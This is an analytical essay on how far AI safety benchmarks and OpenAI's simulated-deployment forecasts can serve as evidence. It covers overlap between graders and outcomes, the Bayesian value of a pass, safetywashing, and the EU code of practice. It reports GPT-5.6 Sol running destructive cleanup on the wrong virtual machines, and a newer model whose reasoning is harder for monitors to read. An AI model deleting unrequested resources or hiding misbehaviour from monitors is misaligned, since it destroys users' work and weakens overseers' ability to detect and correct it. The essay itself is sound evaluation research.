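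False alarms would be fairly easy to measure. People could read a few hundred labeled replies from the simulation and a few hundred from real use, without knowing which were which, and count the mistakes in each group. Missed cases would be much harder to measure, because if the grader misses 10 per 100,000 replies, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 unlabeled replies to find one. A grader from another company could narrow the search by picking out replies for people to check.

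The audit for new misbehavior has a similar gap. Williams and colleagues found no new kind of misaligned behavior in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, and concluded that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. That limit assumes the audit detects any behavior that appears at least ten times in the sample. If the audit can't detect some kind of deception, both the simulation and the real conversations will seem free of it.

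### The version with public conversations

Outsiders can't repeat the study because it depends on private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat's public conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and in 63.9% of comparisons between two models, the simulation correctly predicted which would do better.

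In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used WildChat to test five OpenAI models on 19 behaviours. The pooled correlation between the test rates and rates in real use was 0.65. They also ranked the five models separately for each behaviour, which removes the contrast between common and rare behaviours, and found an average rank correlation of 0.57. They argue that this result reflects real differences between models, not just fixed quirks of the conversations or the grader.

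The argument holds if false alarms raise every model's rate equally, because that doesn't change the ranking. It is weaker if the grader's mistakes depend on a model's style. If the grader often mistakes one model's style for false confidence, that model will rank badly in both WildChat and real use.

Sheahan and Carroll then asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge 15 models from four companies, and acknowledged that this judge might favor models from OpenAI, its own developer. When they repeated the test with o3, an older OpenAI model, as the judge, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. But this check would miss a bias that both judges share.

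A better check is Sheahan and Carroll's comparison with Petri, a tool from Anthropic that tests models in invented conversations. Among the 11 models with results from both methods, the rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. The methods use different prompts and come from competing companies, so a bias toward OpenAI's models is unlikely to explain the agreement. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be measuring general quality, such as how often a model makes things up, and are unsure whether WildChat is informative about the more serious failures that Petri looks for.

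Forecasts based on WildChat were least accurate for misbehavior that involves tools or long tasks, with errors about 37 times larger than for other behaviors. Few people were using chatbots with tools or for long tasks when researchers collected the conversations.

### Limits on what the forecasts cover

OpenAI chose the models, the behaviors and the graders, and it owns the data. The conversations came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and anyone using the models through other software. People who misuse a model on purpose may be more careful about sharing their data, so the measured rates could leave out some of the worst use.

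Each simulation also covers only one reply, so it can't show how a user and a model might influence each other for the worse over an hour of conversation. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure could be far rarer than that, so Williams and colleagues recommend using the method to supplement deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour.

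The team reported several things that count against its method. For example, it corrected an error that had made the baseline look worse, in which it had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Press coverage has been less careful. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* repeated the comparison of 92% with 54% but left out the result against the previous-value baseline. No independent replication appears to have been published, and the few public comments on the team's forum post are about whether models recognize tests, not about the shared grader.

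### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI now uses the method for new releases. It published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but by the time it released GPT-5.6 it had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare those forecasts with the outcomes. OpenAI says it will make such comparisons a priority.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, OpenAI compared two simulations, in which GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continued the same conversations, so that any constant fault in the simulation would affect both. The rate of disallowed sexual content was 0.05% for GPT-5.5 and 0.07% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI reported as a 40% increase. Both rates still include the grader's false alarms. If false alarms made up 0.03% of replies for both models, the true rate would have doubled, from 0.02% to 0.04%.

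OpenAI has also simulated its own employees' use of coding agents, where a mistake can do more damage. In real use, GPT-5.6 Sol once couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, so it ran destructive cleanup on three others and may have erased unsaved work. A monitor reads the models' reasoning and labels such behavior in both simulated and real coding sessions.

*OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the analyst firm Futurum Group, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which the newer GPT-6 Astra received about half as many high-severity labels as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reports that Astra's monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehavior, has decreased. Fewer labels could mean that Astra behaves better or that its misbehavior is harder to detect, and labels from real use would be ambiguous in the same way. Employees' reports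 of deleted files would help distinguish these explanations, because people can notice a missing file without reading the model's reasoning.

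## What the cases share, and how to judge a safety benchmark as evidence

In each of the seven cases, a predictor and an outcome overlap. The table shows what they share, how researchers found or tested the overlap, and what remained afterwards.

| Predictor and outcome | What they share | How researchers checked | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy score and repression | Rules that count jailed opponents | Hill compared four kinds of abuse | Weaker relationships with torture and disappearance |
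| Democracy score and civil war | Grades that record factional violence | Vreeland removed two components | No mid-range pattern in his data, though a later study found one for minor conflicts |
| Epic's first sepsis score and sepsis | Doctors' suspicion of sepsis | Kamran and colleagues left out scores from after treatment began | An AUROC of 0.47, down from 0.87 |
| Toxicity filter and toxicity benchmark | A classifier or its training labels | People rated the same outputs | A real improvement of uncertain size |
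| Refusal score and harm | The rule that a refusal is safe | Researchers examined the graders' rules and split up the scores | Unknown, because nobody measured the harm |
| Biology test score and help for novices | The test questions, if novices answer them too | A laboratory trial used separate tasks | An estimated 1.42-fold gain, with an interval that includes no gain |
| Simulated and real misbehavior | The grader | Researchers compared the forecasts with the old model's rates | About the same accuracy as a forecast of no change, with the same grader still in place |

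Two relationships disappeared when researchers removed the overlap, at least in the first data they tried. The democracy–repression relationship and the toxicity improvement became smaller or less certain. No one has published a test of refusal scores or simulated deployment against an independent outcome. The laboratory trial had an independent outcome but too few participants to settle the question.

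The political scientists and medical researchers could correct for overlap because they had access to the underlying data. Polity publishes its component scores, and hospital records show when a doctor ordered each test. But OpenAI's conversations are private, and MLCommons keeps AILuminate's evaluator secret. Replacing a shared grader also takes more work than dropping a shared item, because someone has to label the outputs again.

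Correcting for a shared definition can remove too much, so the corrected figure may understate how well the predictor works. The two components Vreeland discarded record political hostility as well as violence, and Epic's early scores were based on less patient data.

### When overlap is acceptable

Researchers disagree about whether overlap is a fault. Some think a measure that overlaps with an outcome can't be said to predict it. If jailing opponents lowers a democracy score by definition, the score's match with political imprisonment is weak evidence about how governments behave. Others think a test that samples the harm measures it directly, so the two should overlap. For example, a researcher who asks a model for malware and receives working malware has observed the behavior and doesn't need to predict it.

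Salaudeen and colleagues provide a way to resolve this by judging validity relative to the claim someone wants to make from a score. They first ask whether the claim is about something directly measurable or an abstract concept. They then ask whether the test measured that same thing and, if not, whether the inference relies on an abstract concept in between. For example, a high score on Math Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that a model can solve textbook linear algebra problems, but much weaker evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert.

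Salaudeen and colleagues consider a test's agreement with an outside outcome "trivially satisfied" when the claim is about exactly what the test measured. Researchers still have to show that the test covers the relevant cases and that the result holds in other settings. Applying this approach to safety benchmarks separates three claims that developers often treat as one.

| Claim | Is overlap acceptable? | Evidence needed |
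|---|---|---|
| The model complies with a written definition | Yes, the test should use that definition | Accurate labels on new requests that cover the whole definition |
| The model rarely breaks the definition in use | The definition can be the same, but shared grader errors are a problem | A representative sample of use and a check of the grader |
| The model doesn't cause this kind of harm | No, overlap can't support this claim | An independent outcome |

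A refusal benchmark can support the first claim, and deployment simulation is designed to support the second. The dispute mostly arises when a developer presents evidence for either of these as evidence for the third.

Two measures can concern the same harm without sharing their records or their mistakes. A defender of direct testing could object that no outcome is fully independent, because every outcome needs a definition. A hospital's count of poisonings does depend on what its doctors call a poisoning, but it doesn't change when a grader mislabels a chatbot's answer.

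The stricter view is also difficult to apply to rare catastrophes, since nobody can wait for a biological attack to find out whether a question set predicts one. Researchers can instead test whether the questions predict an intermediate outcome, such as success at harmless laboratory tasks. Their claim then has to be about those tasks, and they need a separate argument for how the tasks relate to an attack.

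### Nine steps for assessing a benchmark

The checks from the seven cases can be put in order, starting with those that need only documents:

1. Write the operational definitions of the predictor and the outcome side by side.
2. Mark every item, source document and grader that appears in both.
3. Drop the shared items, or score them separately, and estimate the relationship again.
4. Split the outcome into parts and see which of them the predictor is related to.
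5. Use only predictor values from before the outcome, and from before anyone responded to its first signs.
6. Have a different grader relabel a sample, preferably people who can't see the original labels.
7. Compare the predictor with the previous-value baseline.
8. Look for an outcome that different people record with different rules and instruments.
9. State the narrowest claim that the evidence supports.

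Suppose that an invented benchmark, TidyTest, asks AI agents to free up disk space. Its designers say that a high score predicts fewer lost files. They tested 24 agents and report a correlation of 0.60 between TidyTest and a "safe use" score based on real sessions. The two definitions look like this:

| | TidyTest | Safe use score |
|---|---|---|
| First mark | The agent asks before deleting | The agent asks before deleting |
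| Second mark | The agent deletes only files that the request covers | The user doesn't report a missing file |
| Who awards the marks | A language model | The same language model |

The first mark and the grader appear on both sides. Scoring the marks separately gives the following correlations. (The example assumes that all the marks have equal variance, and that the pairs of marks not listed here are unrelated.)

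| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Asking before deleting, in the test and in use | 0.90 |
| Deleting only the right files in the test, and no missing files in use | 0.30 |
| Full TidyTest score, and no missing files in use | 0.21 |

Most of the 0.60 comes from the shared mark. The full score is only weakly related to missing files, perhaps because users approve deletions without reading the list.

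The researchers next find that six developers ran TidyTest after fixing a fault that users had complained about. Without those developers' six agents, the correlation falls from 0.30 to 0.25. People then relabel a sample of sessions, and the correlation stays the same. With only 18 agents left, however, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.64, so a real study this small couldn't show that any of these steps made a difference.

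The previous version of each agent is a better predictor. Its record on missing files has a correlation of 0.50 with the new version's record, and so explains 25% of the variation in it. If the old record also has a correlation of 0.40 with the second TidyTest mark, adding that mark to the forecast raises the explained variation only to 25.3%.

An independent outcome would be the number of times users ask a storage company to restore files from backup, but nobody has collected this data. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that agents which ask before deleting in TidyTest also tend to ask in real use. This is useful to know, but it doesn't show that TidyTest predicts lost files.

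### What a pass is worth

Overlap also affects how much a single pass should change someone's mind. Suppose that, before a test, the odds are 4 to 1 that a system is safe, which is a probability of 80%. If 95% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones pass the test, then a pass multiplies the odds by 95/30:

4 × 95/30 = 12.7, or odds of 12.7 to 1

The probability that the system is safe rises to 93%. If developers train their systems on the test's definition of safety, and 85% of unsafe systems pass as a result, a pass multiplies the odds that a system is safe by only 95/85.

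| Unsafe systems that pass | Probability of safety after a pass | Probability of safety after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93% | 22% |
| 85% | 82% | 57% |

In the second row, a pass is almost worthless as evidence of safety, even though safe systems pass exactly as often as in the first row. A failure is still fairly strong evidence that a system is unsafe, because safe systems rarely fail.

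A second test adds evidence only if it catches unsafe systems that the first one missed. If two tests have the pass rates in the first row and make unrelated errors, passing both raises the probability that a system is safe from 93% to about 98%. If they share a definition and a grader, and every system that passes one also passes the other, the probability stays at 93%, and reporting five such benchmarks adds no more evidence than reporting one.

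### Checking a test on deliberately unsafe models

The pass rate of unsafe systems is usually unknown, but researchers can estimate it by creating unsafe systems and testing them. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *When No Benchmark Exists* to check SimpleAudit, a tool for comparing models where no labeled safety benchmark exists, as in Norwegian public services. A language model called the auditor plays the user in a set of written scenarios. Another model, the judge, rates how badly the model under test behaves, and SimpleAudit converts the ratings into a score from 0 to 100.

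Gautam and colleagues had no correct labels to compare these scores with, so they instead required the scores to separate models that differ in a known way, depend mainly on the model under test, and stay stable across repeated tests.

For the first requirement, Gautam and colleagues compared ordinary models with altered copies that had lost their tendency to refuse. SimpleAudit separated the two well, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 1.00. But they acknowledge that this check covers only differences in refusal. It doesn't show whether SimpleAudit would detect a model that is unsafe in another way, such as one that refuses to help with weapons but gives wrong advice about sick pay. If the judge treats refusal as safe, the check also has the same overlap in definitions as a refusal benchmark.

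The second requirement held, since the model under test explained more of the variation in scores than the auditor or judge did. However, all the models in this check came from the Qwen3.5 family, so they may behave similarly and miss the same things. The choice of judge still mattered for serious failures. The smallest judge rated 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated critical or high as "low" or "pass", while two larger judges did so for about 10%.

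The evidence for stability compares the average of ten runs with results from some of the same runs. For ordinary models, the score from one run was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average, while the average of nine runs was only 0.9 points from it. Those nine runs were among the ten, so the two averages had to be close. If the variation between runs is roughly normal, the 8.3-point difference implies that a new ten-run average would typically be about 3 points from the long-run average. That error is small enough for comparing models that differ by 15 points, but not those that differ by 5.

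Gautam and colleagues then compared two families of models, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. Borealis had the higher average score at all four sizes, but in the language category it had a higher rate of critical failures than Gemma at three of the four. Gautam and colleagues recommend reporting such results separately and say that the scores can't certify a model as safe for use.

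### Safety scores that track something else

A safety score can also reflect general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave that name to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They combined 26 chat models' results on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics into a single capability score, then compared its ranking of the models with those from safety benchmarks. For about half of the safety benchmarks, the two rankings were closely related.

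| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get past refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

For most of these benchmarks, capability is a common cause, not a shared definition. A more capable model knows more about both ethics and viruses. A high correlation doesn't make a benchmark wrong, because capability may improve the behavior it measures. But a developer who trains a larger model and reports a better ETHICS score hasn't shown that any safety work succeeded. The WMDP result suggests that hazardous-knowledge scores add little to a general capability score for ranking models by danger.

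In one case the overlap was mathematical. Researchers often use the Brier score to measure calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The score adds a calibration error to a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across chat models, it correlated at 0.96 with accuracy on a general knowledge test. When Ren and colleagues used only the calibration part, the correlation was 0.20.

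Those models are now old, but Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks. After excluding eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems, they found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models quite differently. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more closely related to capability tests than to one another. The findings held for models from both before and after October 2024.

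Desai and colleagues also found that the scoring method mattered more than the subject in predicting how similarly two benchmarks would rank models. In their regression, which covered tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the coefficient was 0.53 for having language models judge both benchmarks and −0.06 for having the same subject. When they divided the scoring methods into three types instead of two, the subject did make a difference (0.14), but the method still mattered more (0.28).

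This is a reason to discount agreement between two safety benchmarks when language models judged both. But it doesn't prove that the judges made the same errors, because free-form tests may also require different skills from multiple-choice tests.

Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other tests of bias. They point out that developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias. Ren and colleagues' results suggest one reason for the link with reasoning. Some BBQ questions can be answered from the accompanying text, while others can't. Scores on the first kind had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, and scores on the second had a correlation of −0.37.

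Safety benchmarks can agree weakly without any of them being flawed. A label such as "bias" may cover several unrelated behaviors, and Desai and colleagues grouped the benchmarks by labels that the benchmark designers had often left vague. Their analysis also didn't remove the effect of general capability, which may inflate some of the correlations.

### What benchmark designers report

Most designers don't publish enough evidence for an outsider to complete the nine steps. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They found that:

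- 78% defined what they were measuring, although nearly half of those definitions were contested, as is common for concepts such as "harmlessness".
- 53% gave some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.
- 35% included a comparison with other benchmarks of similar concepts.
- 31% included a comparison with a more realistic setting.
- 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

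The share that used an independent outcome is probably well below 31%, because a realistic setting can have the same rules and grader as the benchmark. Comparisons with other benchmarks have the same weakness.

These percentages are approximate. Bean and colleagues divided the papers among 29 experts. Each paper had one main reviewer, except for a random sample of 46 that had two. Agreement on those 46 averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers all kinds of language-model benchmarks, not only safety, and leaves out those that companies released without a conference paper.

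Bean and colleagues also provide a checklist for designers. It covers defining the concept precisely, measuring its parts separately, validating any automated extraction of answers, and checking whether a model's errors come from an unrelated skill. Following it would catch many of the problems in the seven cases. But it doesn't include checking whether a comparison measure uses the same definition or grader as the benchmark, so a designer could complete it and still report an inflated match between the two.

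### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026.

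The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), does require evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had proposed these three standards for the EU, along with portability.

Internal validity means that the results are accurate within the test and free from flaws in method. The code's examples include large enough samples, controls for confounding variables, and labelers who work blind. A careful developer could treat a shared grader as such a flaw, but the definition doesn't mention shared graders.

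External validity means that test results can indicate how the model behaves outside the test. Developers may demonstrate it by documenting the test environment, how it differs from real use, and how varied it is. This documentation shows how closely the test resembles real use, but developers can provide it without comparing any scores with outcomes.

Benchmark scores also help determine how much scrutiny a model receives. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks (in practice, tests of dangerous capabilities), and if the developer foresees no materially different risk and knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. A model that qualifies doesn't need an independent external evaluation for that risk. But a new model that scores low because it refuses the questions could look less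 capable than it is. The code addresses part of this problem by requiring developers to allow a safety margin for measurement error, and to draw out a model's full abilities when they conduct a full evaluation.

The code's rules on serious incidents are its most promising source of independent outcomes. Developers who sign the code must look for incidents in police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and must report a death involving their model within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement. Such records don't depend on the developer's grader. Developers must also use what they learn from incidents in their risk assessments, but the incident rules don't require them to check whether the model's benchmark scores had shown any sign of the risk.
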